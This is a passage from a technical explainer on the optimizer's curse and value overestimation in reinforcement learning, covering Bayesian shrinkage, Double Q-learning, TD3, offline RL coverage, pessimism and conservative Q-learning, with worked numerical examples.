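The highest estimate among the 10 good options averages 1.15. Among the 1,000 worthless ones it averages 3.24, so the system is practically certain to take a worthless option. Its disappointment is 3.24 and its loss is 1. Even with only six worthless options, the system would choose wrongly more than half the time.

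In titotal's version, the estimates for half of the 30 charities had errors four times as large as the rest, though these charities were no better or worse on average. The donor picked a poorly measured charity 93% of the time, and chose the wrong type of charity about 70% of the time. Picking the top well-measured charity instead would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

This matters for safety because rarely tried actions, which may include disastrous ones, usually have the noisiest estimates. If flight results vary equally on the two routes, an estimate from one flight on C is about 24 times as noisy as an estimate from 600 flights on A.

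### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the estimate, and a posterior is the updated distribution afterwards. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the average of the posterior is

posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

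where w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²], and each spread is a standard deviation. The formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls the noisiest ones hardest. For titotal's charities, w is 0.8 for the well-measured ones and 0.2 for the others, with a prior mean of zero. A poorly measured charity must therefore have four times as high an estimate to rank equally. With this correction, the donor chose the right type of charity 75% of the time.

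If the prior is correct, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. Across all the cases that produce one particular set of estimates, the system picks the same option, and that option's average true value is, by definition, its posterior mean. The same holds for every other set of estimates, so on average the true value of the chosen option equals its posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that choosing this way gives an average true value at least as high as choosing by the raw estimates.

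The correction biases individual estimates in the ordinary sense. With a prior mean of 0 and both spreads equal to 1, an option whose true value is 3 gets a corrected estimate of 1.5 on average. The system underrates the few exceptional options to avoid overrating the many that only look exceptional.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse does not always make a system more cautious. Rasmusen considers a manager whose current policy is known to be worth 100. If new policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the manager's estimates have the same standard deviation, the manager should adopt a new policy only if its estimate is above 110. If the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the threshold rises to 171. But if new policies are worth 110 on average and the errors have a standard deviation of 15, the threshold falls to 90, which is below the value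 of the current policy.

### A plausible prior that fails

In the earlier example with 10 good options and 1,000 worthless ones, suppose the developer knows how noisy each estimate is, but not that the options come in two kinds, and uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for all of them. Then w is 0.5 for the worthless options and 0.99 for the good ones.

| | Best of the 10 good options | Best of the 1,000 worthless options |
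|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 |
| Average raw estimate | 1.15 | 3.24 |
| With the same prior for all | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| With a correct prior for each kind | 1.00 | 0 |

The correction halves the disappointment, but the system still takes a worthless option and loses 1. The correction does help when there are fewer bad options. It raises the number needed to make the system choose wrongly more than half the time from six to about 60.

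The mistake is in the developer's assumption that these options vary in value, not in the formula. All 1,000 are worth 0. If they varied as much as the prior implies, the best-looking one would have an average raw estimate of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29, and choosing it would be right.

### Where priors could come from

The variance of the estimates (the square of their standard deviation) is a clue to how much the options' true values differ. When errors are independent of true values, it equals the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. The estimates for the 1,000 worthless options have a variance of about 1, all of it from the errors. A developer who noticed this would conclude that the options hardly differ and would pull all of their estimates back to nearly 0.

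Methods that learn a prior from a whole group of estimates in this way are called hierarchical. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu proposed one in 2007 without knowing that Smith and Winkler had used a similar method. The 2007 paper also offered an alternative, the parametric bootstrap, which estimates the bias using data simulated from a fitted model. In his July 2026 post, Gelman says he likes that the paper offered two solutions, but adds that other researchers have cited it only three times in almost 20 years.

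With a hierarchical method, the developer still has to group the options correctly. If all 1,010 options go into one group, the ten good ones barely affect the result. The developer also has to know the size of the errors. Suppose the errors on the worthless options have a standard deviation of 1, but the developer thinks it is 0.8. The true values of these options then seem to have a variance of 0.36, and the best-looking one gets a corrected estimate of 1.17, which ranks it above the good options.

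Titotal doubts that charity evaluators can apply the correction accurately, because they never see a charity's true effect and so can't easily separate real differences from errors. The curse is weaker when errors are correlated, so a correction that ignores the correlation goes too far. The curse is stronger when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The evaluator GiveWell doesn't correct for the curse explicitly, but it discounts weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, because they rest largely on follow-ups of a single experiment. Adding a full correction on top could count the same doubt twice.

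Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", similarly objected that the corrected values depend on further estimates, which may also be wrong. Senn (2008) discusses a related warning from the statistician Philip Dawid. In a Bayesian analysis, an option's posterior is the same whether someone picked the option in advance or because it looked best. Dawid found nothing illogical in this, but thought Bayesians should look carefully at the priors that lead to it.

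Ben-Haim also asks where the priors would come from, and suggests doing without them. A decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard deviations of its error and still meet that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the best of the 10 good options could be off by 6.5 standard deviations and the best-looking worthless option by 2.7, so the method picks the good option. But if the minimum is above about 0.92, it picks the worthless one. The developer doesn't need a prior, but still has to know the size of the errors and choose a sensible minimum.

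### Measuring the chosen option again

Fresh data can remove the disappointment without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes using one set of estimates to choose an option and a second, independent set to predict its value. The luck that made an option look best in the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new estimate is unbiased. In the example with 1,010 options, the system would still pick a worthless one, but the new estimate of that option's value would average 0 instead of 3.24. A developer who then compared that option with a good one would probably notice the mistake.

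But the second set of estimates has to be independent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to find a better policy and reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the researchers used a fitted model to predict what the new policy would achieve, and in 35 of those, it was the same model they had used to find the policy. Only four split their data, fitting one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it.

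Bastani and colleagues found that even splitting the data may not help. Researchers usually make their models favour simple patterns to avoid fitting noise, and two models fitted in the same way can make the same mistakes. A policy that benefits from errors in one model may then look good in the other too. A model that is accurate on past decisions may still predict the results of different ones poorly.

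To see how large the effect could be, they simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no method could do better than random assignment, but the standard analysis still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had predicted gains of 22% to 75%. The same analysis could have produced those predictions even if there were no real gains, though the simulation doesn't show that the predictions are false.

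When past decisions were random, researchers can evaluate a new policy without using predictions. They look only at cases where the past decision matched what the new policy would have done, and give more weight to the matches that were less likely. One of the refugee research teams has begun to do this, and Bastani and colleagues describe its early results as promising. The method works poorly when there are many possible decisions, because few past cases match the new policy and each one can have a large effect on the result.

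## How Q-learning inflates its own estimates

When a system chooses once among fixed estimates, the optimizer's curse tends to make it overestimate the option it picks, and the outcome then shows by how much. Q-learning, a widely used method for learning action values, has the same problem at every update because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates and then trains on that number.

### One update

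Suppose a drone in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning calculates the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over every action a′ that the drone could take next. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target. The reward is real, but the second term is the system's own estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Suppose the drone can take five actions in s′, each worth exactly 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five averages 10.67. With no reward on this step and γ = 0.9, the target should be 9, but it averages 9.6. This happens even if the drone doesn't take the overrated action, because the update uses only that action's estimate.

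The inflated value of s enters the target for the state before it. If s also has five equally good actions, each leading to a state like s′, and the network that stores the values adds new errors of the same size, the highest estimate in s is on average 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27 too high. After discounting, the target for the earlier state is 1.14 too high. Over a long path, the inflation approaches 6. With γ = 0.99 it approaches 66, although no single new error is larger than 1.

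Flying the path again corrects the inflated estimates only slowly. Each update uses one true reward plus the estimate for the next state, which is also inflated, so accurate values have to spread backwards from the states where the task ends.

### When learning fails

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) first analysed this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They had seen Q-learning fail in robotics and chess even when the network could represent good values. They asked what errors in the estimates do while the system is still learning, whereas Singh and Yee had asked how much a system loses if its final estimates contain errors of a given size.

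They assume that n actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. On average, the highest of n such errors lies n/(n + 1) of the way along that interval, so it equals

c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1),

and the target is too high by γc. This is the largest average inflation possible with errors of this kind. If the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, there is none. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the maximum, because many moves lead to places of about equal merit. They expected less inflation in games, which often have few good moves.

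One analysis of when learning breaks down uses tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Because of discounting, the action values along the best path should rise as the system approaches the goal. If a step further from the goal has a higher estimated value than a closer one, the system will generally be unable to choose the best actions.

If every target on the path is inflated as much as possible, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail when γ > 1/(1 + c). Above that limit, the estimate for the second-to-last step, γ(1 + c), exceeds the last step's value of 1. With five actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.94.

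Their second condition is stricter. Suppose the system has learned all the later values correctly and inflates only the first one on a path of L steps. The first two values should be γ^L and γ^(L−1), so the order is wrong if the gap between them is smaller than γc. That gap is tiny when γ is low, because both values are close to zero, and also when γ is close to 1, because they are nearly equal. Even with the best possible γ, they expect learning to fail if

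ε > (n + 1)/(n − 1) × (L − 2)^(L−2)/(L − 1)^(L−1).

For a path of 60 steps with 5 actions, the errors must be below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. If the errors can be as large as 0.1, the system can be expected to learn paths of at most seven steps, and γ must be between about 0.82 and 0.85.

These are conditions for failing to learn the best policy, which happens much more easily than harm. They also assume independent errors and a deliberately unfavourable pattern of inflation. Thrun and Schwartz tested the idea on a simulated robot that had five actions, earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle. They tried six ways of storing the values. Even the best one failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher, and two never did better than random behaviour. With another, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could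 exceed 1.

### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Thrun and Schwartz attributed the inflation to the networks that approximate the values. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random rewards can cause it even when the system stores every value separately in a table.

In one of his examples, a roulette player can make any of 170 $1 bets or walk away for a reward of $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After updating every action 100,000 times with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Every bet returns the player to the same table, so each target includes the highest current estimate. A learning rate that gave recent results more weight reduced the estimates to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

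A greedy player with these estimates would never leave the table. The player would expect to win about $22.65 but would lose about $1.05, the discounted cost of betting forever. The estimate would be about $23.70 too high, although playing would be only about $1.05 worse than leaving.

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and randomly picks one to update after each step. To update A, the system uses A to find the action that looks best in the next state, but takes that action's value from B. Because A and B learn from different experiences, this works like measuring the chosen action again with fresh data.

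If B is unbiased, its estimate equals, on average, the true value of the action A picked. That value cannot exceed the value of the best action, so the estimate may be too low on average but not too high. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 9 and A picks the worse one 30% of the time, the estimate averages 9.7. In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

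However, Double Q-learning can choose better actions than Q-learning even when its value estimates are barely more accurate. Van Hasselt also tested both algorithms on a small grid where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, and reaching the goal gave 5. Double Q-learning earned much more, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer to the true value of 0.36 than Q-learning's.

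### Inflation without noise

Van Hasselt and colleagues later showed that errors from any source can inflate the maximum. Suppose m actions in a state are all truly worth V*, and their estimation errors add up to zero but are not all zero. Let C be the average squared error. Then the highest estimate is at least

V* + √(C/(m − 1)).

With five actions and C = 1, at least one action must be overrated by 0.5 or more. In the mildest case, four actions are overrated by 0.5 and one is underrated by 2. The errors need not be independent, and the result holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions, whereas the optimizer's curse holds only on average. Typical inflation rises with the number of actions, even though the bound falls because it describes only the mildest case.

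"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" gives an example of overestimation with no randomness. Ten actions have identical true values, which follow a smooth curve across the states. Each action's estimate is a polynomial fitted to its exact values at a sample of states, with a different pair of neighbouring states left out each time. The highest of the ten fitted curves is above the true curve almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials match every sampled value exactly but stray further from the true values in between, which makes the overestimation worse. A larger network may therefore not solve the problem.

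The researchers then examined DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learns to play Atari video games from the screen. They compared its estimates with the discounted rewards that its final policies collected, and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the estimates rose.

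DQN already keeps an older copy of its network for calculating targets. In Double DQN, the current network picks the next action and the older copy estimates its value. With all other settings unchanged, the score in *Asterix* rose from 70% to 180% of a human player's, on a scale where random play scores zero. The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

Double DQN changed only the target, so its improvement over DQN is good evidence that overestimation had been making DQN play worse. It scored higher than DQN in 30 games but lower in 18, using settings that other researchers had tuned for DQN.

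### Taking the lower of two estimates

A robot that can apply any amount of force to each joint has too many possible actions to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods address this by training two networks. The critic estimates action values, and the actor learns to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that training an actor to follow a critic's estimates can inflate those estimates too. Suppose one copy of the actor is adjusted slightly to follow the critic's estimates, and another is adjusted by the same amount to follow the true values. The critic's estimates for the first actor's actions will be at least as high as for the second's, but the second actor's actions will truly be at least as good. So if the critic's estimates for the second actor are accurate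 or too high on average, it will overrate the first. The proof of the optimizer's curse uses the same kind of comparison.

They found clear overestimation in simulated walking robots. Double DQN's method did little to help, because the actor changes slowly and the two networks therefore give similar estimates. Their own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

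r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is roughly the action that the actor would take next. TD3 has other new features as well, so they also tested it without this one. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | Without the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

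Taking the lower of two critics' estimates can make values too low. If the critics are each right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors, the lower estimate averages 0.56 standard deviations too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this "far preferable" to overestimation, because the actor learns to choose overrated actions, which spreads their inflated values to earlier states, but avoids underrated ones. They add that the lower estimate favours states where the critics' errors are small, which should make updates safer. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested in 1993 that systems should predict low values where they have little data.

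However, a system that avoids an underrated action may never discover that it is good. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that too much pessimism can reverse the true order of two actions. Suppose one action has an estimate of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and another has an estimate of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If both estimates are correct, the first action is better, but subtracting the uncertainties gives scores of 6 and 7.5, so the system will prefer the second. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) mixes the lower and higher estimates from two critics to reduce this pessimism.

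### When inflation changes the choice

Overestimation can be harmless. For example, Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN plays *Pong* optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. Overestimation also does no harm when every estimate is too high by the same amount, but bootstrapping rarely inflates all values equally.

Suppose a drone can fly into a corridor with one onward action worth 10, or to a junction with ten onward actions worth 9.5 each. If each estimate has a random error between −1 and 1, the corridor's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the junction's ten estimates averages 10.32. Averaging over many updates makes the drone choose the junction more consistently. This mistake loses only 0.5 before discounting, but the same bias favours any state with many uncertain options over a state with a few familiar ones.

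Roulette is another example. Q-learning inflated the values of all the bets by almost exactly the same amount, so their order hardly mattered. It did not inflate the value of walking away, because that action ends the game and its target contains no further estimate. The error therefore biased the comparison between betting and walking away in favor of betting.

A neural network can also make inflation uneven by generalizing from one state to another. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this happens. When an action earns a reward in one state, the network also raises its estimate for the same action in similar states, including the next one. The action is then more likely to have the highest estimate in that next state, which further raises its target in the first state. In the Atari game *Alien*, this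 gave the system a pronounced bias towards repeating its previous action.

### Optimism about untried actions

Some systems overrate rarely tried actions on purpose. Under a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty, a system adds a bonus to its estimates for these actions. If it tries one and the result is poor, the estimate falls and the bonus shrinks, so the system tries other actions. If the result is good, it has found a useful action.

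An exploration bonus shrinks as the system learns more about an action, but Q-learning's inflation can persist in actions it has tried many times. In roulette, every bet loses money on average, so an initial estimate of $0 for each bet was already optimistic. The estimates rose far above $0 and stayed there through 100,000 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

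Van Hasselt points out that a system that mostly acts greedily will try its most overrated actions more often, which can reduce their inflation. Removing the inflation could therefore reduce useful exploration. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) considers this possibility for a new method of improving policies, but suggests that the method could also increase exploration because it is less likely to avoid actions with low but very uncertain estimates. It concludes that the overall effect is hard to predict.

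Correction by trial also assumes that the system can safely try the action. A drone in a simulator can try the motorway shortcut and learn from the crash, but over a real motorway the first correction may come from an accident. A system that learns only from fixed data cannot try the action at all.

### How much overestimation still matters

Recent theory supports the idea that overestimates are harder to remove than underestimates. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds on the size of positive and negative errors in Q-learning, and the bound for positive errors shrinks more slowly. Because these are only upper bounds, the actual errors in a particular run may not follow this pattern.

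The inflation may also grow when several agents act together. Ten drones with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) shows that, if the errors are normally distributed, the upper limit on the inflation from taking one maximum grows with the square root of the number of agents. The limit for ten drones is about 3.2 times the limit for one.

In practice, the best remedy depends on the rest of the system. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 combinations of techniques on 14 simulated robot tasks. More overestimation went with worse performance. But layer normalization, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. In systems that already used general techniques of this kind, adding a correction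 designed for overestimation, such as taking the lower of two estimates, often made performance worse. However, layer normalization did very poorly on tasks where a robot arm handled objects.

Work on humanoid robots fits this pattern. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) found that without layer normalization, taking the lower of two estimates generally worked better than averaging them. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, published later that year by Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, used layer normalization and found that averaging worked better.

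Some recent systems still need an explicit correction for overestimation. The method in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) predicts a range of possible returns and discards the highest predictions when calculating targets. It performed substantially worse without this step.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, because its second network is only an older copy of the first. Their method trains two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, and each set supplies values for the other's targets. The two sets share most of one network. Compared with Double DQN, the method reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47, and its combined score was 31% higher.

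When Nagarajan and colleagues used two completely separate networks, overestimation fell much more and often became underestimation, but the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. In a smaller test on 11 games, they also gave each network its own store of experience, and the estimates fell again while the scores became substantially worse.

Correcting underestimation can help just as little. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) examined systems with very small actor networks, whose critics tended to underestimate values. Several changes to the critics reduced the underestimation but did little to improve performance.

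## Actions the data barely cover

Training usually minimizes an average error over the data, so the error on each action counts in proportion to that action's share of the data. A greedy policy chooses actions without regard to those shares. Route C, the motorway shortcut, made up only 0.1% of the drone's training flights, but the greedy drone flies it every time.

The average error for the three routes was about 0.44. If the estimates for A and B had been perfect, the estimate for C could have been wrong by 0.44/0.001, or about 440, without raising that average. Its actual error was 62. To guarantee from the average alone that a greedy choice loses at most 1, a developer would need an average error of 0.001 or less.

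### Comparing the policy with the data

The same calculation works for any policy. For each action, divide the probability that the new policy takes it by its share of the data, and let M be the largest of these ratios. Then

average error under the new policy ≤ M × average error on the data,

because no action's weight rises by more than a factor of M. If the developer measures the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), the multiplier is √M. For the three routes, that error is about 2.0.

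| Policy | M | Limit from the average error | Limit from the root-mean-square error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.7 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Always C | 1,000 | 442 | 63 | 62 |

Coverage is how well the data represent the actions that the final policy takes, and a low M means good coverage. If the data contain no flights on a route, M is infinite for any policy that uses it. The error on the data then places no limit on the error for that route.

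In a task with many steps, the policy also changes which states the system reaches. Suppose a drone passes ten junctions, and in training it turned left or right at random at each one. Each turn makes up half of the data at its junction, so M is only 2 for a single decision. But if every sequence of turns leads to a different place, a policy that always follows one sequence ends at a place that only one in 1,024 training flights reached.

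Singh and Yee's theorem avoids this problem by assuming a limit on the largest error in any state. In 2003, Rémi Munos derived limits on the loss from average squared errors, which are closer to what training minimizes. In a simple version for policy iteration, if the root-mean-square error on the data is at most ε in every round, the long-run loss is at most

2γ√M ε/(1 − γ)².

This limit is √M times the one that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved for the largest error. Here M must hold for every policy, so no action in any state may make any next state more than M times as likely as it is in the data. Researchers call a number like M a concentrability coefficient.

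The coefficient M can be small when actions lead randomly to many different states. When each action leads to one state with certainty, M is at least the number of states the system can reach. If the data cover 10,000 such states equally, √M is 100. But a root-mean-square error of ε already limits the error in any one of those states to 100ε, so the new bound adds nothing in this case.

Other definitions divide how often a policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that theorems about learning from fixed data often assume such a ratio has an upper limit, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

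A mismatch with the data can make estimates grow without limit even if the policy never changes. The lecture notes *Approximate Dynamic Programming* give an example with two states. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The system estimates their values as w and 2w, and since there are no rewards, the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w.

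If training gives the two states equal weight, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies w by 1.08. Starting from w = 1, the second state's estimate is about 4,400 after 100 rounds. If training instead weights the states by how often the system visits them, a ratio of 1 to 9, each round multiplies w by 0.92 and the estimates shrink towards zero.

According to the notes, the change of policy is an even bigger source of error. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value steers the system towards states whose value it overestimates, and these tend to be bad states with very few training examples.

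### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from data already collected, so it cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. Developers use offline learning where trying actions is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) tests whether standard methods can learn from a fixed dataset, without exploration. "Extrapolation error" is its term for unrealistic value estimates of actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping then spreads these errors to other states.

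Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic method. One agent controlled the robot and collected data. A second agent used the same algorithm but learned only from the first agent's data. They compared the two in three ways:

- The second agent learned from all one million steps of the first agent's training. The first agent had added a lot of random noise to its actions, to make the data more varied.
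- Both agents trained at the same time on the same data, which the first agent collected.
- The second agent learned from one million steps by an expert, an agent that had already finished training.

Across five runs of each experiment, the second agent did significantly worse than the first, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When the agents shared their data, the second agent did much worse in every run. The data included the results of the first agent acting on its own overestimates, but the second agent might overestimate quite different actions that neither agent had tried. With the expert's data, the second agent soon began choosing actions that the expert did not take, and it failed to learn.

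They also describe a small task where the estimates are exactly right for everything in the data and the policy still fails. In state 1, action X earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action Y earns nothing and leads back to state 1. The data contain one example of each, and both are the best action in their state. The learning method estimates an action's value in a new state from examples of the same action in other states. With only one example per action, it gives each action the same value in every state. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.3 for X and 4.7 for Y, so the policy also chooses X in state 2, where X earns nothing.

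Two further experiments suggest that poor coverage was the main problem. In the first, the researchers tested their own method, BCQ, which considers only actions similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimate. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. When they let it choose actions less similar to the expert's, its performance fell and its estimates became less stable. In the second, they used two simple tasks where 5,000 random steps covered the possibilities well, and standard DDPG learned successfully.

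### When standard methods succeed

With enough varied data, ordinary methods can do well offline. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded all of DQN's experience as it trained on 60 Atari games. Each dataset contained about 50 million steps, from the start of training to the final policy. They then trained new agents on these datasets without constraining the agents to stay close to the data.

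In the table, random play scores 0% and the fully trained original DQN scores 100%. QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average, and REM trains on random mixtures of many value estimates.

| Offline method | Median score | Games where it beat the original DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with a newer training optimizer, Adam | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
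| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

Ordinary DQN mostly did worse than the agent that produced its data, as in the Hopper experiments. But changing only the optimizer reversed this in most games, so poor coverage cannot explain all of the shortfall.

These scores may be better than a developer could achieve in practice, because Agarwal and colleagues tested the offline agents in the real games at intervals during training and reported the best result. A developer who cannot run such tests would not know when to stop training.

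They attribute the difference from earlier failures to the size and variety of their datasets and to the choice of algorithm. The original DQN often chose the action with the highest estimated value, so its records include what happened when many of those estimates were wrong. An Atari game also has only a few joystick actions, whereas the robot has a continuous range of movements, which no dataset can cover completely.

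*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also used Atari games, but took the data for each game from a single policy. Existing methods did worse than that policy, but a version of BCQ for games did better than all those methods. Because the games were of the same kind, the comparison supports the idea that variety in the data matters.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A system can account for coverage through pessimism, which means subtracting a measure of uncertainty from each option's estimated value and picking the option with the highest result. An option's pessimistic score is V − b, where V is the estimate and b is a limit on how far V could be from the true value.

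Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a one-line proof of what this achieves, which they believe was already common knowledge. Let m be the truly best option, p the pessimistic choice and μ a true value. Then

μ_p ≥ V_p − b_p ≥ V_m − b_m ≥ μ_m − 2b_m.

The first step holds because p's estimate is at most b_p too high, the second because p has the highest score, and the third because m's estimate is at most b_m too low. The loss is therefore at most 2b_m, which depends only on how well the data cover the best option. For a greedy choice, the limit is b_m plus the uncertainty of the option the system picked, and that uncertainty may be very large.

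Random errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the drone sets b to 62 divided by the square root of the number of flights, which is just large enough to allow for its error on C.

| Route | Flights | Estimate | b | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 399 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 62 | −50 |

The drone now takes A, with a guaranteed loss of at most 5.1, compared with at most 64.5 for the greedy choice. Its actual loss is 0. Any penalty on C above about 2.6, rather than 62, would also have put C below A. But the guarantee holds only if b is at least as large as the real errors.

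The data may cover the best option poorly. The proof also works with any other option in place of m, so the pessimistic choice is worth at least μ − 2b for every option, using that option's own μ and b. A system that has never tried the best option can therefore still do nearly as well as the best of the options its data cover well.

Jin and colleagues extend pessimism to tasks with many steps, using a method that works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it adds the expected reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In each state, it then picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

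If the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors at every step, the total loss is at most twice the sum of the average penalties along the best policy's path. In a task with 20 steps and an average penalty of 0.05 per step on that path, the loss is at most 2. This limit does not depend on how well the data cover other paths, because the pessimistic estimate never exceeds what the chosen policy will earn on average, so overestimation cannot lead the system to choose a badly covered path.

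Their theorem does not assume that the data cover every state or action. For tasks where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, they show that if the data cover the best policy's path well, the upper limit on the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs roughly halve it. They also prove that no method can guarantee a much lower limit in these tasks, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

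### Conservative Q-learning

Counting observations is not practical when a neural network estimates the values, because the system may never visit exactly the same state twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid measuring uncertainty directly. They add a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average estimate for actions that the current policy prefers − average estimate for actions in the data).

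Training minimizes the total, so it lowers estimates for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain, and raises estimates for actions that are common in the data. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single decision, if a policy always takes an action that makes up a share p of the data, the penalty lowers the policy's estimated value by α(1/p − 1). With α = 0.01, the penalty lowers the estimate for always taking C by 9.99, to about 2.0, and the estimate for always taking A by less than 0.01, to about 9.5, so A looks better.

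The estimate for C is still far above its true value of −50, and α would have to be at least 0.062 to bring it down that far. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value no higher than its true value, and that the required α falls as the amount of data grows. Their basic theorem assumes that the system stores values exactly, but they extend it to linear functions and some neural networks.

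In experiments, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several datasets of human behaviour, it was the only method tested that did better than imitating the people.

The penalty can also discourage good actions if most of the data are bad. If an expert's action makes up half of the data, the penalty for a policy that always takes it is α. If the action makes up a tenth, the penalty is 9α, though the action is just as good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share rose. However, a larger random share also leaves less expert data to learn from, which would make the task harder for many methods.

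### Rewards fitted to comparisons

Human preferences cause a further coverage problem, because each comparison measures only the difference between two answers. Suppose people compare answer 1 with answer 2, and answer 3 with answer 4, but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. If the reward model scores each answer separately, it can't learn which pair is better, even from many more of these comparisons.

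*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies what happens when a system acts greedily on a reward fitted to comparisons. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each answer. With more comparisons, the standard fitting method predicts the differences in reward that the data cover more accurately.

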